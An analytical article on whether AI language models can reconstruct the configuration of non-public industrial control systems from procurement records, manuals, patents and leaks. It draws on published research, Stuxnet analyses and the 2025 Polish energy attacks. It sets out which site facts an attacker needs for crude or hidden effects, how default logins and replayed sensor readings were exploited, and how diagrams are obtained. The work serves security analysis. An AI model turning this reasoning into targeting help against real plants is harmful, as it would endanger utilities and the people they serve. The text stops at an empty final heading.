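# Inferring the configuration of non-public systems from open documents with AI

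## What a configuration is and why outsiders lack it

A system's configuration is the particular way its owners have set it up. For a waterworks, it includes which pumps the works has, what computers run them, how those computers connect, and what limits the engineers have chosen. Anyone can learn from a textbook how waterworks clean and pump water, but hardly anyone outside the company knows these details about a particular works. The owners of power stations, waterworks and military networks do not publish their configurations, so an attacker who wanted one has normally had to break in and look.

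Inferring a configuration from open documents means working out the same details from outside, using material such as procurement records, product manuals, patents, job advertisements and leaked files. Analysts used to do this by hand. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can process far more text than an analyst can, and some people now think they could make it unnecessary to break into a system for information. The replacement claim is that AI inference from documents can replace learning about a system from inside.

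### Type-level and site-level knowledge

A configuration is the particular equipment, versions, connections, settings and current state of one installed system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of the word. One covers choosing a system's functional units, placing them and defining how they connect. Another covers the conditions, parameters and specifications that describe a system or component. An outsider would want both kinds of information, because the correct limits for one pump are of little use if the system has a different pump installed.

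Some of this knowledge is type-level, meaning it holds for every system of a kind. A controller's manual, for example, applies to every unit of that model, wherever it is installed. Site-level knowledge is true of one installation only, such as its wiring, addresses and limits. Which model a plant uses is a site-level fact, but an outsider who learns it can then read the manual, so product names are more useful to outsiders than they seem.

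### As designed, as built, as it runs today

Even the owner has to keep track of how engineers designed the system, how contractors built it, and how it runs today. The nuclear industry has had to distinguish these strictly, and *Configuration management in nuclear power plants* (2003), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, has a term for each. Design requirements set out what a part must do, with its capacities, dimensions, limits and settings. The physical configuration is the installed equipment and its software. The operational configuration is the state of that equipment at a given moment, such as on or off, open or closed, running or idle.

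A plant's design and the way it is run can differ without anybody having made a mistake. In one of the IAEA's examples, the design calls for a storage tank to stay at least 76 percent full, while the plant's own procedure keeps it above 90. Someone who had only the design documents would know the correct design minimum but could be wrong about how full the plant keeps the tank. Operators may also run an automatic system by hand for a while, or fit temporary connections for a test, without breaking the rules.

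Documents also fall out of date as systems change. The IAEA warned that managers of older nuclear plants, after years of modification and maintenance, may have little assurance that the documents match the plant. Suppliers of finished, "turn-key" plants had not always handed over all the design documents. The warning is more than twenty years old, but it concerned one of the most tightly regulated industries in the world, and there is little reason to expect better records from a small water company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in six other countries do not expect better either. NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* tells owners to check how old and how complete each document is, compare it with what their engineers believe, and watch network traffic for unrecorded changes. It adds that where an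 owner never had a process for recording changes, the knowledge may survive only with the staff.

Many owners lack a complete list of what they own. Honeywell surveyed 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure in May and June 2026, and only 21 percent reported a complete inventory of what was on their networks, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026). Honeywell sells building and industrial control equipment, so it has an interest in such a finding, and much of the survey dealt with building systems such as heating and cooling. Still, the result fits what the agencies assume. Secrecy is only part of the reason outsiders lack configurations, because often there is no complete, current description to find or steal.

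### The parts of a control system

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. The main US government guide to protecting it is NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). NIST released a new draft of the guide on 21 September 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*.

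A controller is a device, often a small industrial computer, that keeps a quantity close to the value engineers want, called the set point. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with the set point and sends a command to a pump or valve. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

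Every reading and command inside the controller has its own address. Engineers often give these addresses plainer names that follow the site's conventions, as Green, Krotofil and Abbasi describe in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017). Process comprehension is the understanding of how a particular plant's equipment and control system together run its physical process.

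Staff run the plant through an operator screen, or human-machine interface, which displays readings and the state of the process and lets staff change set points. A data historian is a central database that collects readings over time for later analysis. The plant diagram, or piping and instrumentation diagram, shows how pipes, instruments and other components relate to one another. It includes mechanical parts that no computer controls. Green and colleagues give the example of check valves, which let water through in only one direction, whatever command the controller sends.

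Owners also try to keep the control network apart from the office network and the internet. A firewall filters the traffic between them. A buffer zone goes further by preventing any traffic from passing directly from one side to the other. A one-way gateway is hardware that lets data out but physically cannot let any in. The strictest arrangement is an "air gap", which means no connection at all. The NCSC and its partners write that most modern OT systems no longer have one by default, because owners want remote maintenance and want operating data in their business systems. The arrangement a site uses is part of its configuration.

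### A fictional waterworks

Quillmere is an imaginary waterworks that takes water from a river, treats it and pumps it up to a reservoir above a town. The company's website explains this on a page for schools. An outsider still doesn't know twelve things about the waterworks.

| No. | Group | Unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Products | Make and model of the controllers |
| 2 | Products | Software version on the controllers |
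| 3 | Products | Product behind the operator screens |
| 4 | Products | Product that serves as data historian |
| 5 | Arrangement | Which controller runs which pumps and valves |
| 6 | Arrangement | Which sensors send readings to which controller |
| 7 | Arrangement | How the control network is separate from the office network |
| 8 | Arrangement | Where the purely mechanical safeguards are |
| 9 | Addresses, settings, state | Network addresses of the controllers |
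| 10 | Addresses, settings, state | Address inside the controller for each reading and command |
| 11 | Addresses, settings, state | Set points and alarm limits |
| 12 | Addresses, settings, state | What is running, open, shut or out for repair today |

All twelve are site-level facts, but they go out of date at very different rates. The make of a controller may stay the same for decades. The NCSC and its partners warn that information about OT stays useful to an attacker for longer than information about office computers, because the equipment stays in service so long. A software version lasts until the next update. An engineer can change a set point in a minute, so fact 12 may be out of date by the time anyone has written it down.

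Quillmere is a bespoke system, which means that someone designed or assembled it for one site or user and that knowledge of other systems carries over poorly. A bespoke system can use standard parts, and Quillmere's came from catalogues. Its builders combined them to suit one river and one hill, and later engineers changed the system as pumps wore out and the town grew. Someone who knew the neighbouring works thoroughly might guess the products correctly, if both companies use the same supplier, but would do much worse on the addresses and limits. Some military systems also have components that a contractor built to order and manuals that no outsider can buy, so even type-level knowledge of them is hard to get.

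Michael Assante and Robert Lee, two specialists in industrial control system security, made this central to their account of how such attacks unfold. They argued that the underlying engineering and the physical process shape each control system, and that the resulting designs are unusual enough that an attacker needs extensive knowledge to affect one in a meaningful and deliberate way (Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*). The qualification "deliberate" matters because they rate simple disruption as significantly easier than manipulating the process by design. A controlled effect is a physical result that the attacker has chosen and may also have to hide from the operators, while a crude effect is an unplanned stoppage or disturbance.

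Recent attacks on American water systems appear relatively crude. Help Net Security reports that by early August 2026 attackers had hit systems in at least seven US states through controllers reachable from the internet, and that operators lost monitoring or control.

### Two ways of finding out

Open-source inference is working out undisclosed facts from material that a person can get without entering the target. The term comes from intelligence work. *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), defines open-source intelligence as intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information, which includes paid material. Inference goes further by using what the documents contain to work out something that appears in none of them.

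Intrusive reconnaissance is learning about a system by entering the system, its premises or its owner's networks without permission. NIST counts both physical and logical access without permission as unauthorized, so a stranger who walks into Quillmere's pump house and reads the labels is doing intrusive reconnaissance, as is one who logs in from abroad.

Some activities fall between open-source work and intrusion. Assante and Lee place web searches and Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, in the planning phase of an attack, but that phase can also include queries that the attacker sends to the target's own machines. Reading what a search engine has already collected is open-source work, while querying the target is at least a step towards intrusion, even if the attacker never gets in.

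Someone who reads leaked files doesn't have to break into anything, so the files belong with open-source material. But in many cases they are available only because somebody else broke in earlier, perhaps at a supplier. Assante and Lee had already noted that information from a compromised third party can let an attacker skip the whole first stage, in which an intruder would otherwise study the target. Evidence from leaked files may therefore show that one attacker can avoid a break-in without showing that break-ins have become unnecessary.

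### The replacement claim in four premises

The replacement claim holds only if all of the following are true.

1. The documents contain the facts that the attacker needs.
2. AI can find those facts and join them.
3. The result is accurate enough to use unchecked.
4. The attacker needs nothing else that intrusion supplies.

The first premise does not depend on how good the AI is. If no document mentions or implies Quillmere's alarm limits, a better model will not find them. Language models matter for the second premise because the facts may be scattered over hundreds of files that each look harmless until someone combines them (the mosaic effect).

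The third premise is easy to overlook because a model that has joined the pieces will usually produce an answer that looks complete. The obvious way to check the answer is to look inside the system, which the inference was meant to make unnecessary. Research also has the least to offer on this premise. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had covered the collection and analysis of material well but had neglected its verification.

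As for the fourth, in Assante and Lee's account the first stage of an attack gives the intruder ways through the target's defences as well as information. An attacker who knew all twelve facts about Quillmere without having broken in would still need a way through its defences.

Even if inferred facts need checking, documents may still help an intruder know where to look and spend less time inside the system. This is a much weaker claim than saying that documents can replace reconnaissance inside the system, and it is easier to defend.

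What makes the strong version worth examining is its consequence for attacks on many targets at once. Suppose an attacker wants controlled effects at *N* sites that use similar equipment. Type-level study costs some amount *T*, and the attacker pays it once. Site-level study costs *S* at every site. The total is

*T* + *N* × *S*,

and for a large *N* nearly all of it is site-level study. As long as that study requires a separate break-in each time, with a separate risk of discovery, the diversity of the targets slows the attacker down even where each one is poorly defended. If a model could do the same study from documents, *S* would fall towards the price of running the model, and knowing a hundred waterworks would cost little more in human effort than knowing one. The sum leaves out the cost of getting into each site and of testing the attack, which is why so much hangs on the fourth premise.

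People in the industry do say that differences between systems slow attackers. Robert Lee, who now heads the OT security company Dragos, told reporters in Japan on 20 November 2026 that from the 1980s until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each physically destructive attack from scratch. Substations in Washington and Tokyo, for instance, had different equipment and means of communication (HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*). His end date suggests that this protection had begun to weaken before language models could have had much to do with it.

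Others give AI a larger role. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort OT demands have often discouraged hackers, and that security specialists now say powerful AI models are dramatically lowering that barrier. These specialists sell protection, and their claim is about expertise in general. A model that explains how controllers work lowers *T*, but whether it also lowers *S* depends on what it can learn about a particular site.

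## How much an attacker must know

How much an attacker must learn about a site depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who only wants to know whose controllers Quillmere uses needs one or two facts. Stopping its pumps for an afternoon may take only a few more. But to overfill the reservoir while the operators' screens show a normal level, an attacker would need nearly all twelve facts, and a mistake in one of them could make the attack fail. An inferred configuration that is good enough for one of these goals may therefore be useless for another.

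### Three aims

An attacker's three possible aims are recognition, a crude effect and a controlled effect. Recognition means finding out what a system is, and it requires the least knowledge. Usually the attacker wants to know what kind of plant it is and what products it uses. Occasionally the attacker has to pick out one installation among many similar ones, which requires more knowledge.

A controlled effect can be something other than an explosion. Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, sorts attacks on physical processes by whether they damage equipment, damage production or make the plant break rules it has to comply with. The worked example is an attack aimed at lasting economic damage at a simulated chemical plant. Access is the first of five stages in such an attack, followed by discovery, control, damage and cleanup.

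Assante and Lee's Industrial Control System (ICS) Cyber Kill Chain has two stages. The intruder first studies the target and gets in, then develops, tests and carries out an attack on the physical process. Green and colleagues pointed out that the model treats developing and tuning the attack as a single step and gives little detail on which facts the attacker needs or how to get them. Their paper is about that step.

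### Flooding a tank without anyone noticing

Green and colleagues built a small water system in a laboratory with the kind of equipment real utilities use. It had two tanks, with pumps and valves between them, and a controller with an operator screen beside it. A second device reported to a remote control centre, and a data historian stored the readings. The researchers then set out to achieve a controlled effect, which was to overflow the second tank with water from the first without the operators noticing.

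They compared five kinds of internal record that an attacker might use.

| Record | What it contains | What an attacker would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Controller configuration | How the controller runs the process, which sensors and valves it uses, its built-in safety functions | Often the meaning of each address, if the copy has no engineers' notes |
| Operator-screen configuration | What operators can see and change, how the screen converts raw readings | Much of the detail, if only the compiled working file is available |
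| Historian configuration | Plain names matched to addresses, which readings managers care about | Most of the control logic |
| Network traffic | Which devices exchange data and how often, live values | What each value stands for |
| Plant diagram | The whole physical design, types and sizes of equipment, mechanical parts | The controller's own safeguards and addresses |

The same record can be easy or nearly impossible to use, depending on where the copy comes from. The copy of the controller's program on an engineer's laptop had titles and comments that linked an address to, for example, a certain valve. The copy the researchers took from the controller had none, and they judged it extremely difficult to understand without other material. A data historian or a diagram could fill many of the gaps. Green and colleagues wrote that matching the physical process to addresses, names and control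 functions is among the most time-consuming parts of the work.

Their small plant also had an extra level sensor in the first tank, which reported to the remote control centre. Water missing from the first tank would have gone into the second, so this sensor would indirectly reveal what was happening there. An attacker who didn't know about it and falsified only the local operator screen could still have set off an alarm at the control centre. The plant diagram showed the extra sensor, but the researchers needed live data to know what operators would normally see on their screens.

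They concluded from this that an attacker has no single source to consult. They also thought that the necessary knowledge is hard to get from public sources, and that people often build it up through hands-on work in real plants. They noted some exceptions. A pump manufacturer's website may state how long a pump can run dry before it breaks, and utilities tell the public how to report a fault. Attackers in Ukraine had used such fault-reporting information to jam a call centre's phone lines so that customers could not report power cuts.

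The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Green and colleagues had designed the plant and had every record of it, so they could show what each record added. They did not have anyone search public documents for the same facts, and their remark about public sources rests on experience. They also did not try to find the smallest sufficient set of facts. When they wrote in 2017, matching addresses to equipment across several files was slow work for a specialist. A language model may do this much faster now, but it would need the files, and all five kinds in the table are internal.

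An intruder who can watch the plant run may need fewer documents. In *Towards Reverse Engineering of Industrial Physical Processes*, Ceccato, Driouich and colleagues describe a tool they wrote that repeatedly reads a controller's memory while the plant runs normally. From the way the numbers change, it estimates which are measurements, commands or set points, and how they depend on one another. They applied it to a simulated water treatment plant with three controllers. The tool produces only an approximate model, but it needs no manuals or drawings. Here access takes the place of documents, which is the opposite of the replacement claim.

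### Stopping a plant with only a diagram

Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, doubted that attackers need so much knowledge. They reviewed ten earlier studies of attacks on control systems and found that researchers had used several kinds of record to prepare the attacks. The attacker they imagined had only an abstract diagram of the plant. It showed which sensors and set points influence which control decisions, and which valves or other devices those decisions move. It did not show whether a sensor measures temperature or pressure.

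This attacker could falsify the readings of one sensor and had one attempt. The aim was to make the plant shut down as fast as possible, before the operators could react. The researchers used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers have studied since 1993. They ran 748 simulations, covering about two and a half years of operation, under 14 conditions. One was undisturbed operation, and the others had faults that occur in real plants, such as sticking valves. They used two versions of the control system, one with 16 sensors and one with 10.

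The study counted an attack as near-optimal if it hit one of the three sensors that caused the fastest shutdowns, and compared its attacker with one who picked a sensor at random. In the first version of the control system, the diagram led to a single sensor, which was among the fastest three in every set of tests. A random choice would have had a 3 in 16 chance of hitting one of those three. With the simplest kind of false reading and no disturbance, attacking the sensor found from the diagram shut the plant down in about 11 minutes, while random choices that caused a shutdown took 2.7 hours on average.

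The second version gave weaker results. The diagram narrowed the choice to three sensors, and the attacker had to pick one blindly. For two of the three kinds of false reading, two of the three candidates were among the fastest. For the third kind only one was, which gave the attacker a 33 percent chance of picking one of the fastest, against 30 percent for a random choice from all ten sensors. Even then the diagram helped, because all three candidates stopped the plant, in 4.4 hours on average, while three of the ten sensors never did.

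The random attacker's results may matter more than the comparison. With no disturbance, the simplest false reading shut the plant down within nine hours on 15 of the 16 sensors in the first version, and within seven hours on 7 of the 10 in the second. The diagram mostly made the shutdown faster, and an attacker who only wanted a stoppage could often have succeeded without it. The simulated plant shuts down whenever it leaves its safe operating range, so an attacker can cause a stoppage without knowing the limits of that range.

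Several assumptions make the task easier than it would be at a real site. Only 52 of the 748 simulations modelled an attacker who knew nothing about the chosen sensor. In all the others, the attacker knew the highest or lowest reading the sensor had ever given, which no plant diagram contains. The simulations leave out how the attacker gets in and changes the reading. They also have no operator who might notice a strange reading and take over by hand. At a real plant, an attacker would first have to find the device and address that correspond to a symbol on the diagram.

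Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues write that many plant diagrams are public, but they also list phishing and bribery as ways to get one, and the defence they find most promising is to keep such diagrams secret. They also derived the abstract diagram from network traffic for more than 20 university buildings, but they had to listen on the network to do it. Their attacker therefore knows far less than the one in the water experiment, but may still have to steal that information.

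Their result is compatible with Green and colleagues' paper, although they present it as a challenge. Green and colleagues wrote that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than obvious disruption that operators notice at once, and a plant shutdown is disruption of that kind. The simulations show how little knowledge a crude effect can require, but they don't change what is known about the requirements for a controlled one.

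### What Stuxnet's makers had to know

The best-known controlled effect is the damage Stuxnet did at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, interfered with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. How many it destroyed remains uncertain. A loss of 1,000 would have been more than a tenth of the peak number Iran had installed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*.

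In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a German control system specialist, analysed the Stuxnet code to work out what its makers must have known. The earlier of its two attacks raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges at Natanz, which were arranged in cascades of 164, each with 15 stages. The attackers had to know how many centrifuges belonged to each stage, which valves could cut them off, and how a separate pressure controller at each stage opened a relief valve. They also had to know which sensors could reveal the attack.

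Very little of this was in any textbook on enrichment. Iran's centrifuges kept breaking, so its engineers had added valves, sensors and a protection system that kept a cascade running when individual machines failed. Iran's design descended from European plants that ran without such equipment. In the terms used for Quillmere, Natanz was a bespoke system full of catalogue parts. Its controllers were standard Siemens products that anyone could buy and study, but Iran had devised the arrangement itself.

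The attack also had to stay within narrow bounds. It isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each targeted cascade, and targeted only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute thought this could damage many machines without making the operators suspicious. The code also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the operators saw nothing unusual. Langner estimated that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

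Two of his conclusions bear on the replacement claim. He thought the attackers could not have learned enough from network traffic and computer configurations at Natanz, even with a thorough break-in. He suspected they drew on the same experts who had earlier supplied Iran with sabotaged equipment. He also thought they must have tested the code on a working copy of a cascade with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently. The United States and its allies may have had such a copy, but an ordinary criminal group could not have built one.

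Even then, the knowledge could go out of date. Langner wrote that any change in the configuration could have made the attack ineffective or crashed the program, which would have alerted Iran's engineers. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade, and either change would have made the pressure attack useless. The later version attacked the speed of the rotors instead and was much simpler and less stealthy.

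All this is Langner's reading of the code, and he had no access to the people who wrote it, but he could check some of it against published pictures. In 2008 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, toured Natanz with photographers, and the official pictures showed control-room screens. On one screen, rows of green dots represented centrifuges. Langner counted the dots and found that they were grouped into the same stages as in the code, SC Magazine Australia's *Stuxnet a 'perfect match' to Iran nuclear facility, photo reveals* reported. He told the magazine that Iran had tried to keep such details secret and that the press staff had evidently not realised what the screens showed.

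The photograph resolved a mismatch between Stuxnet's code and the cascade layout that analysts had worked out from details disclosed earlier by an Iranian official, Gholam-Reza Aghazadeh. In the code, the stages ran in the opposite order, so the largest, with 24 centrifuges, was the tenth rather than the fifth (Langner's *Applying Aqazadehs revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011)). Langner later learned the positions of valves and sensors from a frame-by-frame study of Iranian television footage. By 2013 he had concluded that Iran did not much mind showing its cascades.

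Langner already had the code, though, when he looked at the pictures, so he knew what to look for and could tell when he had found it. Someone without the code would have seen only green dots. Even with both the code and the pictures, he could only assume that certain objects above the centrifuges were the relief valves, and he could not find the software he expected on the control room's screens. The pictures show that a site-level fact about a secret plant can reach the public by accident. But Stuxnet's makers must have learned it some other way, because the pictures came too late for their pressure attack, which was apparently running by late 2007.

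Langner argued that power stations, substations and chemical plants use standard products from a handful of suppliers, in similar or even identical configurations. An engineer who knows one plant can therefore use most of that knowledge at another, if the product and version are the same. Green and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that two waterworks may look alike but differ in scale, age and equipment, so an attacker would have to study each one separately.

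Langner was partly thinking of a different attack from Green and colleagues. He expected someone to hit many sites at once, with modest effects and without trying hard to hide, while they meant an attack that produces a chosen effect without operators noticing. If both were right, standard equipment would make crude effects easy to repeat, but controlled ones would remain difficult. An attack in Poland twelve years after Langner's paper came close to testing the claim about crude effects.

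### Thirty Polish sites and a heating plant

On 29 December 2025, during snow and hard frost, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms' controllers stopped working, and grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, calculates in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that losing even all 30 would not have endangered the Polish grid.

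The attackers seem to have needed hardly any knowledge of the individual farms. Each site had the same kind of remote-access gateway, which was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many. The attackers had erased most of the logs, and CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in. Most of the equipment they damaged behind the gateways still had the manufacturer's default login. Default logins are type-level knowledge because they are the same on every unit of a model until somebody changes them.

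Other details suggest general preparation. The attackers damaged many of the controllers with a corrupted copy of the manufacturer's software. None of the sites used that version number, so the attackers had probably obtained the software elsewhere. Within a site, they went through the devices in order of network address, at least partly automatically. If the attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the next in that part of the network. An attacker who knew each site well would be unlikely to work this way.

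A password other than the usual one was enough to protect the operator computers at some sites. The attackers tried to break it, failed, and left those computers undamaged. The US agencies quoted in *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* stressed that default logins are a weakness not limited to any one manufacturer and told owners to change them immediately.

The attackers had prepared by changing settings on some operator computers three weeks before the attack and searching the network at several sites on 25 December. But they were looking for devices they already knew how to damage, and nothing in CERT Polska's account suggests that they understood how any one farm ran. The attackers were capable, and such attackers may choose a crude effect because it is enough for them. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat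 Facilities in Poland* reports that CERT Polska linked them to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB, while other companies suspected a different Russian group.

On the same day, the group also attacked two combined heat and power plants. At the larger one, which supplies almost half a million customers, an intruder had spent months in the network and stolen information about the plant's operations, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same group. The attackers then tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software stopped them, and the months of reconnaissance did not produce even a crude physical effect.

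The smaller plant heats the homes of 50,000 people, and investigators took more than three months to find out what had happened there. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) found that the attackers had come from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach its equipment. The network's settings allowed any device on it to connect to any other. The attackers scanned it and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default login.

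The attackers spent the next week exploring the network. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they searched for control equipment, failed to get into the firewall, and on Christmas Day connected to three controllers, probably to study them. Four days later they stopped controllers and locked the staff out of them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers and restored the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat. Maintenance was under way at the time, so the staff first blamed a contractor's mistake.

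This effect was also crude, though physical, and causing it took more knowledge of the site than the wind farm attacks did. The attackers had to find the controllers and learn enough to stop them. They also tried to reach some motor drives but looked for the login page in the wrong place, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete, CERT Polska thinks. An intruder could have found the page by looking more carefully, but someone working only from documents would have had to know that the owner had moved it.

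The Polish case supports Langner's view of crude effects, at least where owners have bought the same equipment and left it in its default configuration. It offers no evidence about controlled effects, because the attackers apparently did not attempt any. Standard equipment saved the attackers most of the study, but they still had to break into each site before they could damage it.

### What the three aims would take at Quillmere

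For the imaginary waterworks, the evidence suggests roughly these requirements. "Helps" means an attacker could probably manage without the fact but would lose time or certainty.

| No. | Unknown fact | Recognition | Crude effect | Controlled, hidden effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make and model of the controllers | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2 | Software version on the controllers | Helps | Helps | Needed |
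| 3 | Product behind the operator screens | Needed | Helps | Needed |
| 4 | Product that serves as data historian | Helps | No | Needed |
| 5 | Which controller runs which pumps and valves | No | Helps | Needed |
| 6 | Which sensors send readings to which controller | No | Helps | Needed |
| 7 | How the control network is separate from the office network | No | Needed | Needed |
| 8 | Where the purely mechanical safeguards are | No | No | Needed |
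| 9 | Network addresses of the controllers | No | Needed | Needed |
| 10 | Address inside the controller for each reading and command | No | No | Needed |
| 11 | Set points and alarm limits | No | No | Needed |
| 12 | What is running, open, shut or out for repair today | No | Helps | Needed |

An attacker needs little more than product names to recognise what kind of site Quillmere is, since its own website says it is a waterworks. Telling it apart from its neighbours is harder. Stuxnet had to make a similar distinction, because it reached around 100,000 computers worldwide but was meant to damage centrifuges at one plant. Its code checked whether a controller's configuration matched the target's before acting. To single out Quillmere in the same way, an attacker would also need part of facts 5 and 6.

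The crude effect needs only three of the facts, and an intruder can learn two of them, facts 7 and 9, during the intrusion. The Polish attackers found out by trial and error how networks were connected and which addresses were in use. A document with both would have saved them some effort, but it would not have included the fact that helped them most, that nobody had changed the default passwords. An outsider can find a default password in a manual, but usually has to try it to learn whether it still works.

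The twelve facts needed for the controlled effect take very unequal amounts of work to learn. Fact 1 may be a single product name. Fact 10 is a list with a line for every pump, valve and sensor that the attacker wants to use or spoof, and fact 11 is another such list. A few of the facts might not matter for a particular plan. If Quillmere had no historian, for instance, the attacker would have one fewer system to hide from. But an attacker could hardly know which facts to leave out without first understanding the process.

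Fact 12 is different again, because it may change several times a day. Stuxnet's makers did not try to learn this kind of fact in advance. Their code monitored the process from inside the controllers and began the pressure attack only when a particular combination of conditions occurred. However good the documents were, an attacker at Quillmere would need a similar way to observe the plant as it ran.

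## What published documents reveal

The first premise of the replacement claim is that documents contain the facts an attacker needs. Few people publish a document to describe a configuration. A water company advertises a contract to get bids, a manufacturer posts a manual so that customers can use the product, and an engineer lists past projects to get the next job. They include the technical details that serve their purpose and have no reason to include others. A document's purpose is therefore a fairly good guide to which of Quillmere's twelve facts it may contain.

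### Procurement records

Many countries require public bodies to advertise large purchases so that any qualified supplier can compete. The buyer publishes an invitation describing what it wants, and often a later notice naming the winner and the price. If Quillmere's owner wanted to replace some controllers, its invitation might include site-level facts, such as how many it needed and which existing products the new ones had to work with, because bidders couldn't set a price without them.

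Even secretive buyers publish such details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has used procurement records to study how China's military acquires AI. In 2021 it reported on 343 contracts for AI equipment, from a sample of more than 66,000 records that military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. Only about one record in 190 was relevant, so most of the work was sorting the records.

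Two later CSET studies used language models for much of that sorting. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The models extracted the value of each contract, the winner and the other bidders. The researchers found that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and examined more closely the 338 that won two or more. The 2,090 notices that gave a value added up to $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

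Award notices name suppliers but contain little about the products, so for *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 of the military's requests for proposals from the same two years. They used a small OpenAI model to translate the requests and extract the main details, and checked part of its work by hand. Many requests were surprisingly specific, even about space and cyber operations. One asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

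The researchers think the military published so much because it wanted bids from commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry. Such companies know little about military systems, so the request has to explain what the military wants. A waterworks also has to explain what it wants when it invites bids from companies that don't know its systems.

Both studies covered only public notices. McFaul and colleagues warned that their sample did not represent all of the military's AI purchases and that a set of notices from early 2023 was missing. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied included no major weapons systems, and the researchers could not find out whether any request had led to a working system, whether the military had adopted it, or how well it performed.

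That last gap matters most for inferring a configuration, because a request describes a system that does not exist yet. It comes even earlier than the design documents that the IAEA warned may not match the plant. The winning bidder may propose something else, and the engineers who install the system may change it again. CSET wanted to learn about China's priorities and suppliers and did not try to reconstruct an installed system. Its studies show that a secretive organisation can publish thousands of specific requests, but not that an outsider could use them to work out how one of its networks is set up.

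Procurement records are dated, which helps readers judge what is still accurate. A ten-year-old award notice may still list the right controllers, but probably not the right software version. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they used are no longer online, so someone who saved copies has information that a newcomer cannot get.

### Manuals, patents and second-hand equipment

A manual describes a product and almost never a particular site. It can contain the default password, the format of the controller's addresses and the allowed range for an alarm limit, but not the limit that Quillmere's engineers chose. The manual's age hardly matters as long as it covers the version that the site still uses.

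In February 2019, analysts at FireEye, a US cybersecurity company, looked through public manual collections and manufacturers' websites for information about industrial control systems. The company presented the findings at that year's Virus Bulletin security conference (FireEye, 2019). Technical documentation for some industrial equipment was widely available, in the same collections as manuals for humidifiers and game consoles. It explained how products worked and which other devices they were compatible with, and it sometimes helped identify specific plants that used them. Manufacturers have a motive to name their customers, since a well-known plant is good advertising.

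The analysts also searched online shops and auction sites in June 2018. They found safety systems, satellite communication equipment, and software from major control system manufacturers for sale. A buyer can take such a product apart and test it to learn what the manual leaves out.

In 2017, attackers used malicious software known as Triton to interfere with the safety controllers at an industrial plant, and accidentally shut the plant down. The controllers communicated in a format the manufacturer had not published, yet the attackers understood it. The security company FireEye did not know how they had learned it, but suggested they might have used a demonstration copy of the engineering software or bought a controller. FireEye's analysts later worked out the format by studying the product.

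Secrecy therefore protects a product less well than it protects a site, because an outsider can buy another unit of the same controller but can't buy a copy of Quillmere. FireEye still thought only sophisticated and well-funded attackers had the skill to take products apart and write such software, although it added that the growing supply of equipment was making the work easier. It made that judgement before language models could help much with either task.

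Patents also reveal how a type of system works. An applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so a patent can explain a control method more thoroughly than a sales brochure. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. But companies patent many things they never build, and they word their patents broadly to cover variations. The finished product may also differ from the early design in the application, and a patent rarely mentions who has installed the product.

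FireEye's analysts did not list patents among their sources. Patents would add little to the manuals for Quillmere's catalogue products, but they might be more useful for made-to-order military components, which have no public manual. However, governments can keep patent applications secret on security grounds, so the most sensitive inventions are the least likely to appear in published patents.

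### Job advertisements and staff profiles

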